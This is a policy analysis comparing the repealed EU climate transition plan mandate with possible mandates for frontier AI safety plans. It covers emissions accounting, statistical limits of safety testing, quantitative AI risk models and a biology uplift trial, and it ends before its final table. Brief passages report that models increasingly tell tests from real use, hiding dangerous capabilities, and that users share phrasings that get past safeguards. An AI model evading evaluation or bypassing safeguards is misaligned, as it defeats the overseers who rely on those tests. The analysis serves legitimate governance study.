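# Differences between cutting carbon emissions and managing frontier AI risk, and what they mean for laws requiring company plans

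## What did the EU's climate plan law require, and why consider it for AI?

A climate transition plan sets out how a company will make its business compatible with limiting global warming, including targets, measures and funding. Most companies that have one wrote it voluntarily. In 2024 the European Union (EU) adopted a law requiring large companies to adopt such plans and carry them out. The requirement was in Article 22 of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (Directive 2024/1760), which otherwise covers human rights and environmental harm in companies' operations and supply chains. The EU repealed the article in February 2026, before it applied to any company.

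Article 22 is an example of a plan mandate, a law that requires a company to adopt a plan for a public goal and, in stronger forms, to carry it out. Its design, called the climate template here, is a possible model for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models already write plans for limiting severe risks, and some governments have begun to require them. But carbon emissions and AI risk differ in ways that could matter to such a law. A company can count its emissions, but there is no agreed unit for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Climate policy aims to bring emissions down to net zero, where removals from the atmosphere balance any remaining emissions, whereas most AI policy aims to let development continue safely. Engineers know many ways to cut emissions, but central technical problems in AI safety are still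 unsolved. AI also changes much faster than the energy system does.

### What Article 22 required

The directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. The consolidated text (European Union, 2025) required these companies to "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan. The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and with the EU's target of climate neutrality by 2050. Where relevant, it also had to deal with the company's exposure to coal, oil and gas.

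The article then fixed what the plan must contain:

- Targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, resting on "conclusive scientific evidence". Where appropriate these had to be absolute cuts, in total tonnes and not per unit of output, for the company's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those elsewhere in its value chain (scope 3).
- The means of reaching the targets, which the text calls decarbonisation levers, and the key actions planned. These could include changing what the company sells or adopting new technology.
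- An explanation of the investment and funding behind the plan, in figures.
- A description of the role of the company's management and supervisory bodies, in other words its board.

Every 12 months the company had to update the plan and describe its progress towards the targets.

Under recital 73, part of the explanatory preamble in the text of the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, the duty was one of means and not of results. If a steelmaker planned to halve its emissions by 2030 and missed because the hydrogen supply it had counted on never arrived, the miss alone would not have put it in breach. It would have been in a much worse position if it had adopted the same plan and then made none of the investments in it. Companies could choose how to cut their emissions, but the recital defined what counted as conclusive scientific evidence. The evidence had to be independently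 validated and consistent with the 1.5°C limit as defined by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

The duty to carry out a plan was the law's strongest requirement but had the weakest enforcement. National authorities had to supervise the "adoption and design" of plans, and the article on their powers did not mention execution. Recital 73 reads "at least" adoption and design, which left room for stricter national rules. A company that reported a transition plan under the EU's separate sustainability reporting rules counted as having adopted one, but it still had to carry out and update the plan. Each country had to set its maximum fine at 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or higher. The directive's rule on compensation for victims covered only failures to prevent or end harms under Articles 10 and 11, so nobody could use it to claim damages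 over a neglected climate plan.

### The repeal

In June 2025, the Council of the EU's *Presidency fourth compromise text, additional changes* (2025) proposed replacing the words "put into effect" with something closer to the reporting rules. Parliament and Council reached a deal in December 2025, and the final law removed the whole article with the words "Article 22 is deleted". That law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), is known as the Omnibus I Directive because it amends several laws at once, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 26 February 2026. Member states had until July 2027 to write the original duty into national law, so it was repealed well before any company had to comply. The rest of the due diligence directive remains for a smaller group of companies and applies from July 2029.

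Disclosure is what remains at EU level for companies in general. As Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* explains, companies under the sustainability reporting directive must still report on their transition plan if they have one. They no longer have to have one. (Financial supervision also makes use of transition plans, but those serve a different purpose, the soundness of banks and insurers.)

Few replacements for Article 22 exist elsewhere. In *Who is Planning for Net Zero?*, Gupta, Lecavalier and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the only regulation in the world that required corporate transition planning. They also count 142 transition planning policies aimed at companies, in 33 jurisdictions, but these include policies that only recommend plans or ask only for disclosure. The United Kingdom has consulted on a mandate, despite open opposition from investors.

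A legislator could borrow the design of Article 22 but would have no results to learn from. No company ever filed a plan because of the article, so there is no record of compliance and no effect on emissions to examine.

### Frontier AI, its risks and its safety frameworks

Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models. Most of the severe risks from these models involve misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, for instance to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, in ways they cannot correct. Preventing loss of control is a major aim of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend.

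Climate change and frontier AI both pose tail risks, meaning small chances of very large harm, though some specialists would dispute the word "small". *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 272 AI risk experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. They ranked dangerous capabilities, racing between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe. These ratings are judgements, not observed frequencies, because many of the harms have not yet happened.

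Developers' main written response is the safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. These frameworks commonly provide for testing the limits of what a model can do and for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In its Preparedness Framework, which is typical in tone, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing for major releases and its reasons for releasing a model, subject to redaction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 53% for transparency.

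Some of this planning is now required by law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, on general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power, which DLA Piper (2025) gives as 10^25 operations. California requires large developers to "write, implement, and comply with" a published framework (California Legislature). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the US to mandate outside audits. Its framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

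Requiring developers to plan is not new, and California's law already contains a counterpart to "put into effect". But none of these laws gives developers a public numerical goal with dated interim targets, as Article 22 gave emitters.

### The case for borrowing the design

When a power station burns coal, the warming affects people who never bought its electricity. If a released model helped someone start an epidemic, the developer would likewise bear only a small part of the loss. In both cases, a company that considers only its own losses will take too much risk with other people's lives. Competition makes this worse. An essay in the magazine Resources compares AI to "climate change on steroids", global in reach and possibly irreversible, and argues that without federal rules no AI company has an incentive to slow down. A duty that binds all developers would ease that problem, since a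 careful company's competitors would have to take precautions too.

Companies also know more than regulators about their own operations. Regulators can see a finished product, but companies make the choices that determine its safety earlier and in private. Saeri and colleagues make a strong claim about AI, that only the company can identify, assess and manage the risks of its own systems. Similarly, a steel company knows its furnaces better than a ministry does. Article 22 suited this situation because the state set the goal, while the company decided how to meet it and committed to a written plan.

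A plan also gives outsiders someone to question. In a commentary for the London School of Economics, Jackson, Rose and van Asselt write that companies with voluntary climate plans focused on distant targets and disclosed little about near-term action or capital spending. Readers could seldom compare plans, and companies that missed or dropped a target faced few consequences. A law requiring companies to give figures for funding, state the board's role and report progress each year is aimed at those weaknesses.

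The same weaknesses are visible in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, although securing weights arguably matters more for catastrophic risk. Among the large listed companies that Saeri and colleagues examined, 85% of general-purpose AI developers publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk of AI, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample excludes several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that voluntary AI commitments may not be enough, since voluntary climate commitments often achieved little.

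There is some evidence that legal requirements change how companies behave. After the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. This is encouraging, but the requirement was to disclose emissions, which companies knew how to measure, rather than to make a plan.

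The repeal of Article 22 is a reason not to copy it for AI if the objections to it also apply there. Legislators gave two main grounds for the repeal. They thought the administrative burden on companies and authorities was disproportionate, and they saw a risk of legal uncertainty. The burden objection is much weaker for AI. Article 22 covered companies across the whole economy, while a frontier AI law would cover perhaps a few dozen at most, several of them very rich and most already writing safety frameworks.

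Legal uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Jackson and colleagues cite *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2024), in which a Dutch appeal court accepted that the world must cut net emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030 to stay within 1.5°C, but held that it could not turn this figure directly into an obligation on one company. If courts struggle to derive a company's duty from a goal as precise as 1.5°C, they may struggle more with AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a planning duty without proper requirements for implementation can become a tick-box exercise, and that auditors have little experience of checking plans that rest on assumptions about the future. They suggest starting with the largest emitters and asking for credible steps rather than guaranteed outcomes, both of which would be easy to write into a law for AI.

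### What existing comparisons of climate and AI cover

Writers on AI governance often turn to climate policy, but mostly for lessons about states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the IPCC and the climate treaties as models for a scientific basis that governments keep up to date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, to scientific consensus, available substitutes and money for poorer countries. It adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. The *Resources* essay draws lessons about public wealth funds, help for displaced workers and local opposition to infrastructure.

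Saeri and colleagues come closest to discussing company duties. They describe how climate reporting moved from scattered voluntary statements to a common framework in 2017 and then to mandatory standards, and they place AI risk reporting at the start of the same process. But a company can comply fully with a reporting duty without making any plan. None of these works examines whether a law like Article 22 would suit AI developers, so most of the argument on that question is inferred from the directive's text and from what is known about cutting emissions and managing AI risk.

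### When does a difference matter?

Comparing AI with carbon dioxide can be useful even though the two differ in many ways. Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons often just list differences, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use that comparison and found that in many of them it is useful without the two technologies having to be alike. It supplies concepts, lessons from failures, or the finding that a policy that worked for one technology would fail for the other. Hatz allows, though, that transferring a policy directly requires closer similarity.

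Copying a statute is direct transfer, so the similarity between climate and AI matters, but a difference counts against the climate template only if some part of the mandate depends on it. For example, emissions come from chimneys and AI models run in data centres, but no part of Article 22 depends on that difference. The targets, however, would be meaningless if companies could not express their emissions in tonnes. Even if the targets do not carry over to AI, the board's role may do so unchanged.

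The table breaks the mandate into the parts to test. The right-hand column lists the assumptions each part seems to need. These are inferences, because the legislators did not list their assumptions.

| Part of the mandate | What it relies on in the climate case |
| --- | --- |
| A public goal (1.5°C, climate neutrality) | Governments agree on a limit, and scientists can relate it to emissions |
| Dated targets up to 2050 | Companies can count their emissions, and the desired direction is down to net zero |
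| Named means of cutting emissions | Working methods exist, or engineers can foresee them |
| Quantified investment | Those methods have a price that a company can estimate |
| A stated role for the board | Directors control the activities that cause the harm |
| An update every 12 months | Neither the problem nor the remedies change much within a year |
| A best-efforts duty to put the plan into effect | Outsiders can tell a real attempt from a pretence |
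| Supervision of the plan's adoption and design | An authority can judge from the document whether the plan fits the goal |

The parts also depend on one another. Targets require a goal, and the investment figures mean little until the company has chosen its methods. If yearly updates prove too slow for AI, the law can simply require them more often. Lacking a goal would be a much bigger problem, because the law would also lose the targets and much of the supervision.

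## Can a company's AI risk be measured as its emissions can?

The targets in Article 22 relied on companies counting their tonnes of carbon dioxide, many of which a company can calculate from its own bills. Researchers have begun to estimate parts of AI risk too, but in one detailed example the top of the estimated range is about 200 times the bottom.

### From litres of diesel to degrees of warming

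Companies usually calculate their emissions instead of measuring the gas that leaves their chimneys and exhaust pipes. They multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the quantity of greenhouse gas that one unit of the activity produces. The UK government publishes factors for the fuel companies burn, the electricity they buy and the distances they travel.

For fuel, the factor comes from chemistry. A litre of diesel weighs about 0.84 kg and is about 86% carbon, so it contains roughly 0.72 kg of carbon. Burning joins each carbon atom, with an atomic weight of 12, to two oxygen atoms of 16 each, which makes a molecule of carbon dioxide weighing 44. The carbon dioxide therefore weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon, or about 2.65 kg per litre of diesel. If a haulage company's lorries burn a million litres in a year, the sum is:

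1,000,000 litres × 2.65 kg per litre = 2,650,000 kg, or 2,650 tonnes of CO2

An auditor can check the litres of diesel against fuel invoices. The factor that converts litres to emissions changes little, because it depends on diesel's carbon content. The UK government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026) lists no major changes for fuels.

The lorries' exhaust counts as scope 1. Electricity for the company's warehouses counts as scope 2, usually calculated from the national grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. Scope 3 includes emissions from making the lorries and from many other activities at other companies. Emissions that one company reports under scope 1 are often counted again under another's scope 3. The haulier's 2,650 tonnes, for instance, also count towards the scope 3 emissions of the oil company that sold the diesel, so adding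 up every company's total would overstate the world's emissions.

Tonnes of CO2 then convert into warming. Warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, and it makes almost no difference who emitted it or in which year. In its 2021 assessment the IPCC gave a best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. (This proportionality is also what lets scientists state a carbon budget, the total CO2 that people can still emit while keeping warming below a stated limit, which IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, puts at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.)

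Take a steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If it carries on for 25 years it will emit 250 million tonnes, and its contribution to warming will be:

0.25 billion tonnes ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes × 0.45°C ≈ 0.0001°C

If its emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero over the same 25 years, it would emit half as much and cause half the warming. The difference is about 0.00006°C. That is tiny, but anyone can calculate it from the company's plan before the company has built a single new furnace. The uncertainty about the 0.45 matters less than it seems to, because the same number applies to every company. If the true figure is 0.3 or 0.6, a steelmaker that halves its CO2 has still halved its contribution. (The conversion is less tidy for methane and other gases, which stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time.)

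### How many clean tests would prove that a failure is rare?

Developers can measure their models' capabilities with benchmark scores or time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Developers' safety frameworks mostly base their thresholds on such capabilities. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability is only a source of risk. The amount of harm also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they try to do with it and how well their targets defend themselves.

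An alternative is to run the model many times and count the failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 30 of 1,000 test prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is around 3%. This method works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, because a tester who has seen no failures cannot tell whether the rate is zero or just low.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester can rule out any value of *p* so high that a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value that survives, the 95% upper bound, is the one for which

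(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. At a rate of one in a million, a model used 100 million times a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

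A large developer can run three million automated prompts. But for a catastrophe affecting a whole society, the natural trial is roughly a year of using the technology, and showing that the yearly chance is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Even for trials that are easy to run in large numbers, the formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble deployment, and real use breaks both conditions. Some users try to make the model fail, and one who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards can reuse it or post it online for thousands of others, so failures come in clusters. Customers also connect the model to tools and data that the testers never tried. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before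 release. Three million trials without a failure are therefore good evidence about the next million trials of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about what happens after release.

### A risk model for ransomware

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago, because there had been too few meltdowns to estimate their probability by counting them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual solution to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a large accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities.

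Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI adapted this approach to AI in December 2025. They want developers and regulators to be able to say, for example, "if a model scores above this level, expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". Their basic formula multiplies how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain succeeds, and the harm if it does. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

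The method has six steps. First, the modellers choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a way in. They document one ransomware scenario most fully: a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Second, they split the scenario into factors: the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage of the attack, such as gaining access, taking control of more machines and collecting the data, because the attempt fails if any stage fails.

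The third step is to set a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using security companies' surveys, police and government reports, and an outside expert's judgement.

| Factor | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | (a product of several steps) |
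| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | ransom $50,000 to $400,000, plus recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best estimates gives the baseline:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These inputs involve a good deal of judgement. To estimate ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started from an assumed 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and took about 200 of them to be ten-person gangs. They assumed that 40% of the gangs target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that remain get in through a software flaw. That leaves nine or ten. More cautious and more generous versions of the same estimate gave 1 and 40 gangs. With everything else held fixed, and before any effect of AI is included, the yearly loss is about $10 million with 1 gang and about $410 million with 40.

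In the fourth step, the modellers pick indicators of what AI can do. They used two sets of 40 security tasks: Cybench, which has hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or patch. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of performance would change each factor. For example, they estimate how many gangs there would be, and how often they would get in, if an AI system could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.

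This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person in each round, and only nine of the 43 specialists Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different security specialists. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

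The last step is a simulation with 100,000 runs. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that this expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values together. With the best AI models of autumn 2025 and the simulated experts, estimated yearly losses in the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. For an AI system able to solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

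The most likely value for the 2025 models, $103 million, is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the later figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is well above its peak. When Murray and colleagues compared averages with averages, AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the expected loss in the other two, partly, they think, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. One human expert also gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked.

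The modellers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which is an advantage over a framework that only calls a risk "significant".

The wide range is one difficulty for a law on company plans, and the model's omission of developers' safeguards is another. The model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI available, so a developer could make its safeguards twice as hard to get around and the figure would not change. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for how easily attackers get access, but somebody would have to estimate that as well.

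The figure also describes losses to the world, and it is unclear how to divide it among companies. If five developers offer models that are equally useful to a ransomware gang and one withdraws its model, the gang can use another, and the risk hardly falls. If a sixth releases a model with no safeguards, the other five developers' precautions lose much of their value. A steelmaker's contribution to warming does not depend on its competitors in this way. Each tonne of emissions it avoids keeps a tonne out of the atmosphere, as long as its customers do not switch to a producer with higher emissions.

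### Objections to putting numbers on AI catastrophe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is one of its co-authors, so these criticisms come from people who want such models to work. Jackson and colleagues (a different team from the Jackson and colleagues who wrote about climate plans) point out that nobody can check the models against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood-risk model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply the missing data.

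Another objection is that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. This can bias the result substantially. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each step's probability of success is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If these probabilities are independent of each other, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time on average. If they are all high or all low together, the average is about 22%. The cyber model partly addresses this by tying every factor to benchmark performance and using one expert's answers at a time. Modelling the links directly would be laborious, because ten factors make 45 pairs.

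Jackson and colleagues also warn that the results may be lower bounds, because modelling can cover only some scenarios and the risk from the rest counts as zero. A lower bound is useful for deciding which precaution to take first, but much less useful for showing that a model is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound. They also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the risks of AI, particularly if future systems can tell when someone is evaluating them.

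Their most constructive suggestion is to build several models on different assumptions and see which results they share. Two models might give very different estimates of expected yearly damage and still both show that one precaution reduces it more than another. Such a ranking would be useful in a company plan because a developer could use it to justify its choice of precautions, even though it could not promise to cut its risk by 40% by 2030.

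*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that people cannot list all the events that frontier AI might cause, which they would need to do before assigning probabilities to them. This problem goes beyond what the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty", in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how probable they are. The paper contrasts frontier AI with drug safety, where a regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver but knows what liver damage is and what it costs. It groups climate change with medicines because scientists have defined quantities such as temperature and sea level and have models that predict them.

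In the simplest formula insurers use for catastrophes, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. The insurer therefore needs the rate at which events occur and a distribution for the size of each loss. Someone who does not know what kind of event it will be has no basis for estimating that distribution. Past losses are also a poor guide, since people tend to assume that no future loss can exceed the worst past one.

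Carpenter and colleagues still propose estimating the risk. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, a separate group of insurance underwriters would put a probability and a cost on each, and both would repeat the exercise indefinitely. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Each round of the proposed exercise would include some events that no one had imagined before, which would improve the estimate. But no one could know how many were still missing, and a developer's measured risk would go up whenever someone thought of a new disaster, even if the developer had changed nothing.

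### What did a trial with 153 novices find?

If experts' guesses are the weak point, the natural remedy is to replace some of them with experiments. Murray and colleagues say that controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI would be better evidence than benchmark scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such comparison, on a question that matters a great deal for biological weapons.

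Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to produce a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely, and nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

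The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

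Other results suggest some benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was more likely to reach each of them except one. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). However, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

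Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effects that mattered, so it does not show that AI gives novices no help. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but almost everyone failed. By a standard sample-size formula, reliably detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take about 350 people in each group. Participants in this trial had already spent a total of some 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

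Even a precise answer would have supplied only one factor in a risk model. The modeller would still need to know how many people want to make a weapon, whether they can get the materials (the trial supplied them) and what would happen after a release. Developers have also brought out much stronger models since August 2025. Unlike the carbon in a litre of diesel, which needs measuring only once, this factor needs measuring again for each new generation of models, with hundreds of volunteers each time.

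### Could regulators count computing power instead?

Emissions accounting works partly because regulators picked something easy to count. Joel Christoph argues in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, that the computing power that goes into a model, often called compute, is even easier to count because data centres already meter, log and bill it. He would model AI regulation on the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. The emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%.

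Under this proposal, a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for their runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute, so safety work would save them money.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", but this matters more than the article allows. A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, whereas two training runs that use the same amount of compute can produce models with very different risks, because one developer may guard its model closely while the other publishes it for anyone to modify. Training compute also leaves out a growing part of what makes models capable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied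 after the initial training, and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer. Christoph also acknowledges that a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

The adjustment for safeguards is meant to make permits reflect harm more closely than compute alone does, but evaluators would need the missing measure of risk to set it fairly. Suppose a run needs 100 permits, and the regulator requires only 50 from a careful developer. The discount is right only if the developer's safeguards halve the risk. Carbon accounting uses chemistry to convert litres of fuel into tonnes of emissions, but this discount would come from evaluators with much the same evidence as Murray's experts. Companies could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the evaluators' answer.

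A rough discount could still serve as an incentive. Christoph says that banking regulators also use imperfect risk weights when they decide how much capital a bank must hold. Compute also works for deciding who has to comply, which is how the EU's AI Act uses it, because the measure then only has to catch most of the models that matter. A target in a company's plan needs a much better measure, because the company will try to meet the target as cheaply as it can. A developer could meet a compute target by training more efficiently and end up with an equally dangerous model.

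### Is climate measurement really so much better?

Defenders of AI targets can reply that much emissions accounting is far less reliable than the diesel example suggests, especially for scope 3 emissions, which companies largely estimate. A supermarket cannot inspect every farm and factory that supplies it, so it may multiply what it spent on each kind of product by an industry average. If it then switches to a cleaner supplier who charges more, its estimated emissions go up. A carmaker has to guess how far people will drive its cars over the next 15 years.

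Scope 2 figures also depend on method. The UK's conversion factor for electricity fell by around 26% in 2026, according to Circular Ecology's *DESNZ Release 2026 UK GHG Conversion Factors*, partly because electricity got cleaner and partly because officials changed how they calculate the factor. A company that bought as much grid power as the year before could therefore report scope 2 emissions about a quarter lower without having done anything to reduce them. Even the global total is uncertain by about a tenth. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) gives average emissions of 54.6 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year for 2015 to 2024, plus or minus 5.5 billion.

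Climate change also has a tail risk. Even a precise count of emissions leaves the damage uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the planet will respond to a given amount of greenhouse gas, or how much damage each degree of warming will do. Carpenter and colleagues, who treat climate as one of the better understood risks, cite the economist Martin Weitzman on this point. A small chance of warming far beyond the central estimate may account for much of the expected damage.

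These difficulties suggest that the scope 3 targets in Article 22 would not have been easy to police. Emissions can still be measured far more exactly than AI risk, because an estimate that is off by a quarter, or even by half, is much more precise than a range whose top is 200 times its bottom. Climate scientists can also check their models against a century and a half of temperature records, which include 1.37°C of warming that Forster attributes to human activity.

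Article 22 required companies to count tonnes of emissions, not to measure climate damage. Tonnes are a good proxy even for damage that nobody can predict. If the planet turns out to be unusually sensitive to emissions, each tonne avoided prevents more harm. Cutting emissions reduces both the expected warming and the chance of a disaster, so a company can be sure that emitting less is better without knowing how bad the worst case is.

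AI risk does not yet have a proxy measure like the one emissions provide for climate harm. Compute and benchmark scores can rise while a model becomes safer, or stay flat while it becomes more dangerous. In one month, a developer might strengthen its model's refusals, give the model web access and double its number of users. The developer could report each change accurately and still not know whether its total risk had gone up or down.

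## Is there an AI counterpart to the 1.5°C goal?

Even a developer that could measure its total risk would have to decide how much is too much. Companies covered by Article 22 did not have to make the equivalent decision about emissions, because the law took the 1.5°C goal from the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, so each developer chooses its own.

### From a temperature to a company's target

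It takes several steps to get from 1.5°C to a target for one company. Climate scientists first convert the temperature into a carbon budget. In Forster's calculation, human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, and gases and particles other than CO2 will add about another 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the budget is:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 360 billion tonnes

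This budget counts from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects use up another 7 billion, so a little over 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026. The latest estimate, from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026), is slightly higher at 150 billion tonnes, which is less than four years of emissions at this year's rate of 43.3 billion.

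Modellers then work out sector pathways, which show how quickly each industry would cut its emissions if the world stayed within the budget. Electricity producers usually cut first, because wind and solar power are cheap, while steel and cement makers take longer. A company derives its own target from its industry's pathway, adjusted for its size and starting point.

The simplest way to divide the budget skips the pathways and gives each emitter the same fraction of it as that emitter has of today's emissions. For a steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes a year, the share is:

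10 million ÷ 43.3 billion × 150 billion ≈ 35 million tonnes

If the steelmaker's emissions fall in a straight line from January 2027, this share lasts seven years, so they have to halve by the middle of 2030 and reach zero by the end of 2033. The 25-year decline in the earlier example would produce 125 million tonnes, more than three times as much.

### How exact is that target?

The figure of 35 million tonnes depends on several choices that measurement cannot settle, including the choice of temperature limit. The table applies the same division to the remaining budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C, counted from January 2026, in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026).

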